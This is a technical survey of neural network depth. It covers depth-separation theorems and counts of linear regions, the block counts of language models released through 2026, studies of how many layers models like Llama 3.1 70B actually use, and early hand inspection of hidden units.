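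Feeding the output of one tent map into another gives T(T(x)), which has two peaks and four straight pieces. As x goes from 0 to ½, T(x) rises from 0 to 1, so T(T(x)) rises and falls once. As x goes from ½ to 1, T(x) falls from 1 to 0, and T(T(x)) rises and falls again. Each further copy doubles the number of pieces, so k copies give a sawtooth with 2ᵏ pieces between 0 and 1. The network has k hidden layers of two units each, since the weights into the next layer can include the factors 2 and −4.

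A single hidden layer of n units on one input gives at most n + 1 pieces, so it needs at least 2ᵏ − 1 units for the same function:

| Copies of the tent map (k) | Units in the deep network | Pieces | Units needed in one hidden layer, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 40 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,575 |

Adding layers makes almost no difference at first but a very large difference as the network gets deeper. This is because units within a layer add their outputs, and adding two functions with a and b pieces gives at most a + b pieces, while successive layers feed into each other, which can give a × b pieces.

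A shallow network needs many units even to approximate the sawtooth. The 40-unit network correctly classifies 2²⁰ evenly spaced points labelled alternately 0 and 1. A function with t pieces can cross the halfway level at most 2t − 1 times, so its answers on these points form at most 2t runs of identical values. In any run of three or more points, at least a third of the answers are wrong. Telgarsky deduces that the share of errors is at least (2²⁰ − 4t)/(3 × 2²⁰). A network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units computes a function with at most 100,001 pieces, so it misclassifies at least 20% of the points.

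A function with many regions can still be easy to understand and check. This one has over a million pieces, but each layer only folds the interval in half and stretches it back to full length. If the network stores the tent map T once and runs it 20 times, it needs only seven weights and biases. It is also easy to prove that every input from 0 to 1 gives an output from 0 to 1, because T keeps numbers in that range and so does any number of copies run in sequence. The region count measures the work of going through the pieces one by one, which can be much more than the work of analysing the network by its structure. The structure is plain here because Telgarsky chose the weights, and training is not guaranteed to produce anything so regular.

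### Depth separation

Theorems that show a deep network of modest size doing what a shallower one can do only at enormous size are called depth separations. Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, proved a general one. For every whole number k ≥ 1 and any number of inputs, there is a function with these properties:

- A ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units computes it, counting the output layer.
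- Every ReLU network with at most k layers and at most 2ᵏ units differs from it by at least 1/64, averaged over inputs between 0 and 1.

For k = 20, the deep network has 16,008 layers and 24,012 units. A 20-layer network fails even with a million units. The proof bounds how often a network's function can cross a given level along a line. With m units in l layers, it can do so at most 2(2m/l)ˡ times. Adding layers increases the exponent, whereas adding units to existing layers increases only the base.

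Telgarsky's theorem compares networks of very different depths, and its functions are extremely steep. In the 20-layer sawtooth, moving the input by a millionth can change the output from 0 to 1. In *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2015), Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir found functions of many inputs, with much gentler slopes, for which adding a second hidden layer avoids the need for exponentially many units.

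For greater depths, a separation by a single layer came only recently. *Every Layer Counts* (2026) proves that for every depth k ≥ 2 and every number of inputs d ≥ 2, there is a function for which a network of depth k + 1 needs a width of at most Cd⁴, where C is a fixed constant, while any network of depth k with a width of up to 2ᵈ/(2d(k − 1)) has a mean squared error of at least 1/24. With 50 inputs and k = 3, even a network with five trillion units per layer has at least this error.

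However, these inputs are very unusual because, for large d, they all lie outside any box whose size grows only polynomially with d. *Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks* (2021) explains why such features are hard to avoid. Proving separations at larger fixed depths for well-behaved functions on ordinary inputs would also establish results about logic circuits that known methods have failed to prove.

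Some separations between deep and shallow networks also depend on requiring exact output. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (Krishnan and Mossel, 2026) gives functions of n binary inputs that a network of constant width can compute exactly with n + 1 layers. Any network of depth d and width w that computes them exactly must have wᵈ growing at least as fast as 2ⁿ. But if the output may be cut off after a certain number of digits, a threshold circuit of fixed depth and moderate size is enough.

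The theorems show that depth can save an exponential number of units on particular functions, but deep networks still cannot fit everything. Telgarsky also proved that, given enough randomly labeled points, a deep network of fixed design will almost certainly get at least about a quarter of them wrong, whatever its weights. The 40-unit network fits a million labels only because they follow a pattern that folding can reproduce.

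### The largest possible number of regions

Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, extended the folding idea to several inputs. Let n₀ be the number of inputs, L the number of hidden layers and nₗ the number of units in layer l, with at least n₀ units in every layer. Let pₗ be nₗ/n₀ rounded down. Then some choice of weights gives at least

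(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L₋₁)^n₀ × [C(n_L, 0) + C(n_L, 1) + … + C(n_L, n₀)]

regions. To reach this number, each layer except the last divides its units into n₀ groups, and each group folds one input coordinate pₗ times. The last layer cuts the folded space with straight boundaries, and unfolding repeats those cuts in every copy. With a fixed number of inputs and equal widths, the formula grows exponentially with the number of layers but only polynomially with the width.

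There is a simple upper limit of 2ᴺ for a network with N hidden units, because each unit is either on or off. Serra and colleagues tightened it to the sum of

C(n₁, j₁) × C(n₂, j₂) × … × C(n_L, j_L)

over all lists of whole numbers j₁, …, j_L in which each jₗ is between 0 and the smallest of n₀, nₗ and the values nᵢ − jᵢ for earlier layers i. Roughly, jₗ stands for the number of units in layer l that are off. Only the remaining units pass information on, so later layers have fewer independent directions in which to cut. A narrow early layer therefore limits everything after it.

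For one input and at least three units per layer, Serra and colleagues found the exact maximum, (n₁ + 1) × … × (n_L + 1). They also raised the lower bound for several inputs, replacing pₗ with pₗ + 1 when every layer has at least 3n₀ units. For 96 hidden units, the formulas give:

| Arrangement of the units | Largest number of regions, one input | Largest number of regions, two inputs |
|---|---|---|
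| One layer of 96 | 97 | 4,657 |
| Three layers of 32 | 35,937 | Between 44 million and 148 million |

The advantage of depth depends on having few inputs. Serra and colleagues proved that when there are at least as many inputs as hidden units, a single layer can have more regions than several equal layers with the same total number of units. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, one layer of 22 units can produce every on-off combination, giving 2²², or about 4.2 million, regions. Two layers of 11 can produce at most about 2.4 million. For example, if every unit in the first layer is off, the second layer receives only zeros and cannot divide that region further.

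### The number of regions in ordinary networks

All these formulas concern the maximum number of regions, which requires the best possible choice of weights. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) omits this qualification when it summarises the 2014 result as showing that the number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

Montúfar and colleagues showed that a small enough change to the weights cannot destroy any region. Random weights therefore have some chance of reaching the highest counts, though they noted that this chance may be very small. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the sawtooth network's weights and biases, and most of the pieces disappeared.

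They also explained why random networks should have few pieces. With a single input variable, a unit adds a new piece only where its weighted sum crosses its threshold, so the sum must swing back and forth across the threshold many times to add many pieces. With Telgarsky's weights, every layer receives a signal that swings over the full range from 0 to 1 and has a threshold halfway up, so each swing crosses it. With random weights, the sum usually has moderate slopes and the threshold could lie anywhere, so each unit adds a roughly constant number of pieces, whichever layer it is in.

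Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, proved a version for any number of inputs. If a network has N hidden units and N is at least n₀, the average number of activation patterns per unit volume of input space, taken over large enough cubes, is at most

(T × N)^n₀ / n₀!

For almost all weights, the number of linear regions is close to the number of activation patterns. T is a constant that depends on how steeply the units' sums change with the input and how tightly the biases cluster. Depth does not appear in the formula, but it can affect T. In a network with layers of equal width, the steepness at the start of training depends on the ratio of depth to width. The bound is therefore most informative for networks much wider than they are deep, unlike the sawtooth network, which has 20 layers of two units each.

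Training could still increase the number of regions, so Hanin and Rolnick measured it. In their first set of experiments, they trained fully connected networks on MNIST to a test accuracy of 95–98% and counted regions along lines through the input space. They used 100 lines in each of six runs, and each line passed through the origin and a training image. All the networks started with about one region per hidden unit. The number fell slightly early in training, then recovered, and it stayed within a small factor of its starting value over 20 passes through the data.

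The next experiments used tasks where more regions should help. A network with three layers of 32 units learned MNIST with some of the labels replaced at random, so it had to memorise exceptions. The theory predicts about 96 regions along a line, and the count stayed close to that, rising only slightly with more random labels. Another network of the same shape had to memorise random labels for points in a plane. It began with about 96²/2 = 4,608 regions, almost exactly the maximum for one layer of 96 units, and ended with a small multiple of that. The maximum for three layers of 32 units is at least 44 million. When the task became too hard, training failed instead of producing many more regions.

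The networks were small. The theorem holds during training only if slopes and biases remain well behaved. It also assumes that no two units share weights, which excludes convolutional networks and models that repeat their layers. Hanin and Rolnick expected similar results for convolutional and residual networks but had not checked the details.

Later work supports the main finding for random weights. *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs* (2025) proves that in very wide networks with one input, the expected number of regions is approximately the total number of hidden units. *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (2026) reports simulations of networks with 192 hidden units in which the average number of regions between −1 and 1 falls as depth increases. A single layer of 192 units has 97 regions, two layers of 128 and 64 units have 86, and three layers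 of 64 have 69. The maximum for three layers of 64 is 274,625 regions on the whole line.

Training may not find the rare weights that give a network many regions. *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (2021) argues that functions like the sawtooth are hard to learn by gradient descent, even in networks deep enough to represent them. This resembles the degradation experiment, where good weights existed but training did not find them. In *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization*, Milkert, Hyde and Laine (2023) restricted the weights so that a network of depth d starts with exactly 2ᵈ regions and keeps them throughout training. On simple curves with one input, its approximations were several orders of magnitude more accurate than those of networks with random starting weights. The low counts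 therefore reflect the usual way of training, and designers can sometimes get more regions by changing it.

The number of regions can also overstate how complicated a trained network is. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites evidence that a network computes nearly the same linear function on many neighbouring regions. Further training does not always add regions. In experiments described in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024), the number of regions near the training data dropped late in training, just as the network became harder to fool with small changes to its input.

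Depth still affects ordinary networks in ways that a count does not measure. According to *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026), for typical weights, extra width cannot replace depth if the function must stay exactly the same. The bent boundaries partly explain why. With two inputs, every boundary in a one-layer network is a full straight line, so adding units cannot reproduce a boundary that bends partway across.

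Depth thus permits exponential complexity, but ordinary training does not seem to produce it. The number of regions can still be very large. Hanin and Rolnick's counts of 96 and 4,608 are for lines and planes, whereas an MNIST image has 784 inputs. If the pixels can take any value, a single hidden layer of 96 units with random weights divides the input space into 2⁹⁶ regions, about 8 × 10²⁸, and a verifier may have to check each one. Three layers of 32 units, also 96 in total, always produce fewer regions.

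## How deep today's models are, and how much of the depth they use

The thousand-layer image networks of 2016 did not become the norm. The largest networks today are language models, and most of the big open ones have between 40 and 126 transformer blocks. At four weight matrices per block, 126 blocks equal roughly 500 layers in a plain network. That is more than three times as deep as the 152-layer ResNet of 2015, but only half as deep as the 1,001-layer ResNet.

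### Blocks, width and parameters since 2019

In the table below, width is how many numbers represent each token as it passes from block to block. The figures for models up to DeepSeek-V3 come from OpenAI's, Meta's and DeepSeek's own reports. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), also from DeepSeek, gives those for V4-Pro. The figures for Moonshot's Kimi K3 come from two preprints that examined the released model, *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Those for the two most recent models come from Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a running catalogue of open models.

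| Model | Released | Blocks | Width | Total parameters | Parameters used per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 48 | 1,600 | 1.5 billion | All |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 96 | 12,288 | 175 billion | All |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 126 | 16,384 | 405 billion | All |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 61 | 7,168 | 671 billion | 37 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 61 | 7,168 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
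| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 93 | 7,168 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |
| Meta's 816-billion model | October 2026 | 62 | 8,192 | 816 billion | 42 billion |
| Marin's base model | November 2026 | 48 | 6,144 | 535 billion | 23 billion |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the depth of their leading closed models. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's architecture and size. The strongest current systems could therefore be deeper or shallower than any model in the table.

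Among the models with published figures, depth increased until 2024 but contributed little to the growth in size. Llama 3.1 405B has 2.6 times as many blocks as GPT-2 XL and is about 10 times as wide. The number of weights in a block grows roughly with the square of the width, so the extra width multiplied the parameter count by about 105, while the extra blocks multiplied it by only 2.6. Kimi K3 has 16 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but three fewer blocks. None of the 2026 models in Raschka's catalogue has as many blocks as Llama 3.1 405B.

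Every model in the table from DeepSeek-V3 on is a mixture of experts, in which most feed-forward sublayers consist of many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. A developer can then add parameters without adding blocks or greatly increasing the computation per token.

Between V3 and V4-Pro, DeepSeek added experts and made each one wider, but kept the number of blocks at 61. V3 has 256 experts to choose from in 58 of its blocks, plus one that every token uses, and each expert has 2,048 hidden units. V4-Pro has 384 plus one in every block, with 3,072 hidden units each. Each V4-Pro expert consists of three weight matrices of 7,168 by 3,072, or about 66 million weights. Across 385 experts and 61 blocks, that comes to 1.55 trillion weights, nearly all of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters. The same calculation for V3 gives about 656 billion of 671 billion.

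So the experts account for almost all of the increase. They also raise the number of hidden units in the feed-forward sublayers from about 31 million in V3 to 72 million in V4-Pro. Inspecting V4-Pro unit by unit would therefore mean examining more than twice as many units, even though the two models have the same depth.

Other developers also increased the number of parameters faster than the number of blocks. The next table compares successive models in five series, using figures from Raschka, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). A.X is part of a South Korean government project to build national models.

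| Series | Models compared (all 2026) | Blocks | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | V4 (April), V4.1 (September) | 43, then 40 | 284 billion, then 552 billion |
| A.X | K1 (January), K2 (August) | 61, then 61 | 519 billion, then 688 billion |
| Tencent | April and August models | 80, then 78 | 295 billion, then 770 billion |
| MiniMax | March and June models | 62, then 60 | 230 billion, then 428 billion |
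| Kimi | K2.6 (April), K3 (July) | 61, then 93 | 1 trillion, then 2.8 trillion |

The figure for V4.1-Flash excludes another 196 billion parameters in a separate memory. The number of parameters rose in all five series, but the number of blocks rose only in Kimi. Kimi K3 is deep, and so is the 92-block model that the Chinese company StepFun released in September 2026. Still, the premise that networks became much deeper fits the period up to about 2020 much better than the years since.

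Published layer counts can also overstate or understate a model's depth. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra has 108 layers, but each is a single sublayer: 48 of experts, 12 of attention and 48 of Mamba-2, a recurrent substitute for attention. Its depth is about 54 if counted in blocks of two sublayers. A 1.6-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Meituan has only 38 blocks, but each contains two attention sublayers.

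### Running the same blocks several times

A few recent models gain depth by running some of their blocks more than once. According to Raschka, Inkling 2 Mini, released in November 2026, stores 24 blocks. It runs the middle 12 three times and the first six and last six once, so it applies 48 blocks to each token. GLM-5.4, announced the same month with about 750 billion parameters, runs 28 of its 78 blocks twice, for a total of 106. A 4-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA stores 36 blocks and applies 56.

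The repeated passes can differ. In GLM-5.4, a separate gate for each pass controls how much of a block's output is added to the running total, and on the second pass the attention sublayers attend to only some of the earlier tokens. In Inkling 2 Mini, every pass through the middle blocks starts from the output of the first six blocks, and the second and third passes also receive gated input from the previous pass.

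Reusing weights adds hardly any new ones to read, but it can make them harder to explain. A unit in the middle of Inkling 2 Mini runs three times with the same weights but different inputs, so an explanation of what it does on the first pass might be wrong for the third.

### Changing the connections between blocks

Developers have also changed the residual connections, partly because ordinary ones put later blocks at a disadvantage. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) explain in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that every sublayer's output is about the same size at the start of training, because the model normalises each sublayer's input, but the running total of these outputs keeps growing. If each sublayer adds a vector of length 1 perpendicular to the running total, the total has length √k after k sublayers. The 5th sublayer then adds to a total of length 2, and the 101st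 to a total of length 10. Training could compensate by enlarging the weights of later sublayers, but most training methods penalise large weights.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses hyper-connections, which replace the single running total with several, called streams. It has four, each 7,168 numbers wide. If X is the table of all four streams before sublayer F, the next state is

X′ = BX + C × F(AX).

A mixes the four streams into one input of the usual width, C sets how much of the sublayer's output goes to each stream, and B mixes the streams with one another. This quadruples what the model carries from one sublayer to the next without making the sublayers wider.

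DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when many layers used the basic form of the method. This happens because B replaces the direct path that an ordinary residual connection leaves unchanged, so any enlargement of the signal by B compounds over 122 sublayers.

DeepSeek therefore constrains B so that its entries are never negative and every row and column adds up to 1. The model makes the entries positive, then rescales columns and rows alternately 20 times. A matrix of this kind cannot enlarge the streams overall, and neither can any product of such matrices, so this holds at any depth. Because the columns add up to 1, B also leaves the sum of the four streams unchanged. Like the running total in a ResNet, that sum passes through all 61 blocks with a factor of exactly 1.

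Other developers have adopted the idea. GLM-5.3-Flash, for example, has a width of 4,096 and also uses four constrained streams, according to *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* (2026).

Kimi K3 instead uses Attention Residuals, which give most sublayers a weighted mixture of earlier results rather than the plain running total. The weights depend on the content, as in attention. To limit the overhead, the model divides its 93 blocks into eight groups and keeps one summary of each finished group. A sublayer then mixes at most nine sources: these summaries, the original input and its own group's result so far. A weighted average does not grow with the number of things averaged, so an early result need not be lost among later ones.

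These methods plausibly help later blocks contribute more, but the released models are not proof. V4-Pro also differs from V3 in its attention, optimiser and training data, so its higher scores are weak evidence that the connections helped.

### A thousand layers in reinforcement learning

Extreme depth did return in one field, reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error to choose actions. These networks usually have only two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025), Kevin Wang and colleagues trained networks of up to 1,024 layers to control simulated robots, which learned to reach goals without rewards or demonstrations. Residual connections and normalisation made the training work, and the deeper networks performed 2 to 50 times better than the usual shallow ones, depending on the task.

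With a simulated humanoid, doubling the depth from four layers to eight at a width of 256 also helped more than widening a four-layer network to 2,048 units. Zagoruyko and Komodakis found the opposite for image networks, but they started from networks that were already much deeper than eight layers.

The networks were deep but small. A thousand layers of 256 units have about 67 million weights, less than a twentieth as many as GPT-2 XL. The study shows that some tasks benefit from far more depth than people had been using, but it therefore leaves open whether a language model with 61 blocks would benefit from having 600.

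### Removing blocks from a trained network

A deep network does not necessarily need all its layers. In early evidence from image networks, Andreas Veit, Michael Wilber and Serge Belongie deleted single blocks from a trained 110-layer ResNet and found that, for most blocks, the error hardly changed (*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, 2016). When they deleted a layer from VGG, which has no residual connections, its accuracy fell to about the level of guessing.

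The gradient formula for residual networks helps explain this. Two blocks multiply the gradient by

(1 + F₁′)(1 + F₂′) = 1 + F₁′ + F₂′ + F₁′F₂′.

Each of the four terms corresponds to a path that skips both blocks, goes through one of them, or goes through both. With 54 blocks there are 2⁵⁴ paths, and most go through about half the blocks. But long paths contribute little of the gradient if the F′ are small. If every F′ were 0.1, the paths through k blocks would together contribute C(54, k) × 0.1ᵏ, and the average path length, weighted by contribution, would be only about five blocks. Veit and his co-authors measured the gradient from paths of different lengths in their 110-layer network and found that most of it came from paths 10 to 34 layers deep.

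Language models also tolerate the deletion of layers. Andrey Gromov and colleagues removed up to half of the layers from some models with little effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) lists similar results, including a method that merges the rear layers into earlier ones with little loss of quality. But Csordás and colleagues note that every study of this kind found a larger loss in mathematics. A test of mostly factual questions may not exercise the layers that longer calculations need.

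### What the blocks of Llama 3.1 70B contribute

Effective depth is the part of a network's depth that does distinct, necessary work, and its measured value depends on the test used. Csordás and colleagues tried several tests, mainly on Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 blocks. They used problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths questions, usually ten at a time, because mathematics had been the most sensitive to missing layers.

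They began by measuring how much each block adds relative to the running total. The ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle and rose again only in the last few blocks. Most blocks in the first half partly cancelled what was already in the running total, while those in the second half mostly reinforced it. This pattern of cancelling and reinforcing is a rough guide at best, since a block that erases one thing and writes another can look as if it had only erased.

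Skipping a block gives more direct evidence. Csordás and colleagues ran the model normally and recorded what every block added. Then they ran it again with one block left out and calculated, for each later block,

‖Δ − Δ*‖ / ‖Δ‖,

where Δ is what the later block normally adds and Δ* is what it adds after the skip. A value near 0 means that the later block hardly depends on the missing one. They kept the largest value across all tokens and problems, in case a deep calculation happened only rarely.

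Skipping a block in the first half of the model changed what many later blocks did. Skipping one in the second half affected later blocks much less, but it changed the model's prediction of the next token about as much as skipping an early block did. The late blocks therefore seem to contribute to the prediction largely independently of each other.

Another version of the experiment skipped a block only for the tokens up to some point in the text and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping a block in the second half had almost no effect, except for a few blocks at the very top. This fits how attention works, because a later token can read an intermediate result only in blocks above the one that produced it. Later tokens therefore have few blocks left in which to use a result from block 75.

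Csordás and colleagues also tested whether harder problems use more of the model. To answer a question with several steps, such as finding the birthplace of the author of a certain book, a model might find the author in earlier blocks and the birthplace in later ones. More steps should then involve later blocks. They calculated a depth score, the average block number weighted by each block's influence on later tokens:

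d = (1 × e₁ + 2 × e₂ + … + L × e_L) / (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_L),

where eₗ is the influence of block l and L is the number of blocks. The score did not rise with the number of steps, or with the official difficulty of competition-style maths problems. In worked examples with a smaller Llama model, every part of an arithmetic problem mattered until about the middle of the network, whether it belonged to the first step or the last.

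Csordás and colleagues last compared two models from the Qwen 2.5 family, one with 28 blocks and 1.5 billion parameters, the other with 48 blocks and 14 billion. For every pair of blocks, one from each model, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's running total from the smaller one's, about 1,300 maps in all. The best matches were at the same relative depth, so a quarter of the way through one model corresponded to a quarter of the way through the other. They conclude that the larger model mostly takes smaller steps through the same kind of computation. If it instead did the smaller model's work first and then something new, its last 20 blocks should have had no good match.

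That conclusion is reasonable but probably a little too strong. The maps show where the two models resemble each other most, and a larger model could follow the same order while also computing things the smaller one doesn't. The larger model is also wider, so the comparison does not vary depth alone. Smaller steps can still be useful, too. In the same paper's comparison of 132 open models, deeper ones generally scored higher, even after accounting for other measures of size.

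Csordás and colleagues found that small transformers trained from scratch on mathematics alone did use later layers for later steps of a calculation. The effect was stronger in a model that repeats its layers, and stronger again when models were trained to predict only the answer, not the question. On multiplication and division problems longer than those in training, training to predict only the answer raised accuracy from 36% to 63% in the repeating model and from 41% to 48% in the ordinary one. The way Llama uses its blocks may therefore come partly from its training on general text, where most of what it has to predict remains uncertain however long it computes.

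### Effective depth from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, turned some of these tests into numbers. They studied Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes and defined effective depth in three ways:

- The block at which additions stop cancelling the running total on average and begin to reinforce it.
- The block at which the model's provisional prediction comes within half of its greatest distance from the final one.
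- The block at which the five most likely next tokens first overlap with the final five by more than 30%.

The last two use the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to the running total partway through, as if the remaining blocks added nothing. For the versions of the models trained to follow instructions, the results on GSM8K were:

| Parameters | Blocks | Additions begin to reinforce | Prediction halfway to final | Top five overlap by 30% |
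|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 75% of depth | 82% | 86% |
| 7 billion | 28 | 75% | 93% | 96% |
| 14 billion | 48 | 69% | 88% | 96% |
| 32 billion | 64 | 73% | 92% | 95% |

By the reinforcement test, the share of effective blocks hardly changes with model size, so a deeper model has more of both effective and ineffective blocks. Hu and colleagues read this as a failure to exploit the available depth. The other two columns suggest a milder conclusion. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the provisional prediction gets halfway to the final one only at block 58 of 64. Csordás and colleagues saw predictions begin to settle near the middle of Llama 3.1 70B, but settling evidently takes many more blocks.

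The tests' results can also vary widely with the questions used. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, the halfway test puts the effective depth at 7% on GSM8K, but at 75% and 89% on two other sets of questions. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are simple and somewhat unstable. A statement such as "half the layers are wasted" therefore means little unless the reader knows which test it is based on.

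Hu and colleagues also compared ordinary models with versions trained to write out long chains of reasoning. The reasoning models solve harder problems, but they did not use a larger share of their blocks on each token. Their advantage apparently comes from writing more tokens, each of which requires another run through the whole stack. The models did not use more blocks on harder questions either. By the reinforcement test, the 32-billion-parameter instruction model's effective depth was 43 blocks for everyday language questions, 46 for school maths and 43 for a high-school maths contest.

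### Whether easy predictions need fewer blocks

Averages over whole answers can hide differences between single words. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) follows individual predictions through the layers of four models. It uses the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens that adds a small trained correction at each layer.

One study found that the early layers mostly produce very common words. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, a 32-block research model, the leading candidate for the next token was one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time after the last layer. Later layers replaced around 80% of those early candidates. Words such as "the" typically became the leading candidate around layer 5, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20. When a factual answer had three tokens, as "New York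 City" might, the first appeared around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that harder predictions use more depth. The factual answers support this well, because the later tokens of a name are easier to predict once the first is there. The result for common words is weaker evidence. If the early layers predict "the" almost regardless of context, they will be right whenever the answer is "the", even if the model has not yet computed anything about the sentence. Gupta and colleagues did rule out one form of bias by training a lens on far fewer examples of the most frequent token, which still dominated the early layers. This shows that the early guesses are really there, but it doesn't show that the correct ones are finished predictions.

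In April 2026, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues reported a more controlled test in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* They gave models short stories about families. A two-step story says that Michael has a son called John and that John has a sister called Elizabeth, and the model has to complete the sentence "Elizabeth is Michael's ...". Longer stories chain up to ten relations. The answer is always a single token, so the model has to find it in one run through its blocks.

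The smaller models did badly on both short and long stories and showed little difference between them. In several of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the right answer appeared several blocks earlier for easy stories than for hard ones.

Curth and colleagues also traced how information moves between words. They changed one relation in a story, such as "brother" to "father", so that the answer changed too. Then they ran the altered story and replaced the numbers at one word in one block with those from the original run. If doing this at the altered word restores the original answer, the change has not yet spread to the rest of the text. If doing it at the last word restores the answer, the information has already arrived there. In longer stories, information generally left the altered word at an earlier block. It also tended to reach the last word earlier, though not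 in stories with more varied relations.

Extra training on the task made the differences clearer. After Curth and colleagues retrained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, answers to harder stories appeared later in the network, and the models used many more blocks to pass information between words. But these models lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than those in training. Models with only their attention weights retrained kept that ability and handled longer stories, but showed a weaker effect.

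These results conflict with those of Hu and colleagues. Curth and colleagues attribute the conflict to the earlier study's loose definition of difficulty and its averaging over many tokens. That explanation seems right, though incomplete. A school maths problem is harder than a question about everyday language, but most of the words in its answer may be just as easy to predict. The number of relations in a family story is a much better measure of how many steps a single prediction needs.

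The better-controlled study still doesn't overturn the main finding about Llama. It found differences of several blocks in models with 28 to 40 blocks, and it did not test any model above 14 billion parameters. Both studies that trained models on a narrow task found that the models used more depth for harder cases, while models trained on general text did so only weakly. The present evidence suggests that a typical language model adjusts its use of depth a little, and that a large part of the second half of its blocks refines its prediction of the next token. Most of the measurements come from models with ordinary residual connections and no mixture-of-experts layers, so Kimi K3 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro may behave differently.

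### Why the late blocks still matter

A block can change the model's output even if its contribution is small and later blocks make little use of it. Suppose that after 70 of 80 blocks, one word has a score of 10.0 and another has 9.9. If a later block raises the second score by 0.2, the model produces the second word instead of the first.

Curth and colleagues found a large effect of this kind. On ten-step stories, the logit lens showed one model, Phi-4-Reasoning, reaching up to 50% accuracy partway through the network but only 10% at the last block. The final blocks had often replaced the right answer with a blank line like those on forms, possibly because the prompts lacked the model's usual format. *Write Back the Δ* cites related evidence that late layers can shift predictions towards generic words favoured by training for good behaviour, and that reading the answer from an earlier layer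 sometimes gives better results, so late layers can affect the output even when they make it worse.

Someone inspecting a model by hand may learn more about how it combines facts from the first half of the model, but an explanation that stops there could miss the step that determines the model's output. Exhaustive checking can't skip the second half, because a proof about the output has to cover every block that can change it, and ten maths problems aren't enough to show that a block is idle on all inputs.

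## Reading a network by hand

The first people to inspect trained networks in detail, in the 1980s, studied networks with a few dozen hidden units, far smaller than a model with 80 transformer blocks. They explained only part of what they saw, even though a diagram of the weights fitted on a page.

### Hidden units in the 1980s

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a network on two family trees, one English and one Italian, with the same structure and 12 people each. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", the network had to output the right people. Each person and each relationship had its own input unit, so the input did not show anyone's age or nationality. The first hidden layer had 6 units for the person and 6 for the relationship, the second had 12 units, and the third had 6. The network had 30 hidden units and 576 connections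 in total.

Hinton drew the weights into each first-layer unit as black and white rectangles and read the units' roles from the drawing. One unit separated the English from the Italians. Another tracked generation, with an intermediate value for the middle generation, and a third tracked the branch of the family. None of the six person units encoded sex, which was unnecessary because the relationship already determines the sex of the answer (an aunt is always a woman). One of the relationship units did nothing but predict that sex.

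Training had made the drawing easier to read. After every update, Hinton shrank each weight by 0.2%, so weights that did little to reduce the error moved toward zero. He also trained for 1,500 passes through the examples, although 573 passes without the shrinking were enough to make the error negligible.

He gave clear roles to four of the 30 hidden units, all in the first hidden layer. That layer is the easiest to start with because each weight into it comes from a named input. A unit in the middle layer receives its input from other hidden units, so a reader has to interpret those units before interpreting its weights.

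In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) described NETtalk, a network that turns spelling into speech sounds. It takes seven letters at a time and gives the sound of the middle one. It has 203 inputs, one hidden layer of 80 units, 26 outputs and 18,629 weights and thresholds. The version they examined got 95% of the sounds right in 1,000 common English words.

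For any given letter, about a fifth of the hidden units were strongly active. A few had an obvious role, including one that responded only to vowels, but most were involved in more than one regularity. Sejnowski and Rosenberg therefore calculated the average activity of each of the 80 hidden units for 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, then used a clustering method to group pairings with similar averages. The resulting tree separated vowels from consonants completely. It grouped vowels mainly by letter and consonants more by sound.

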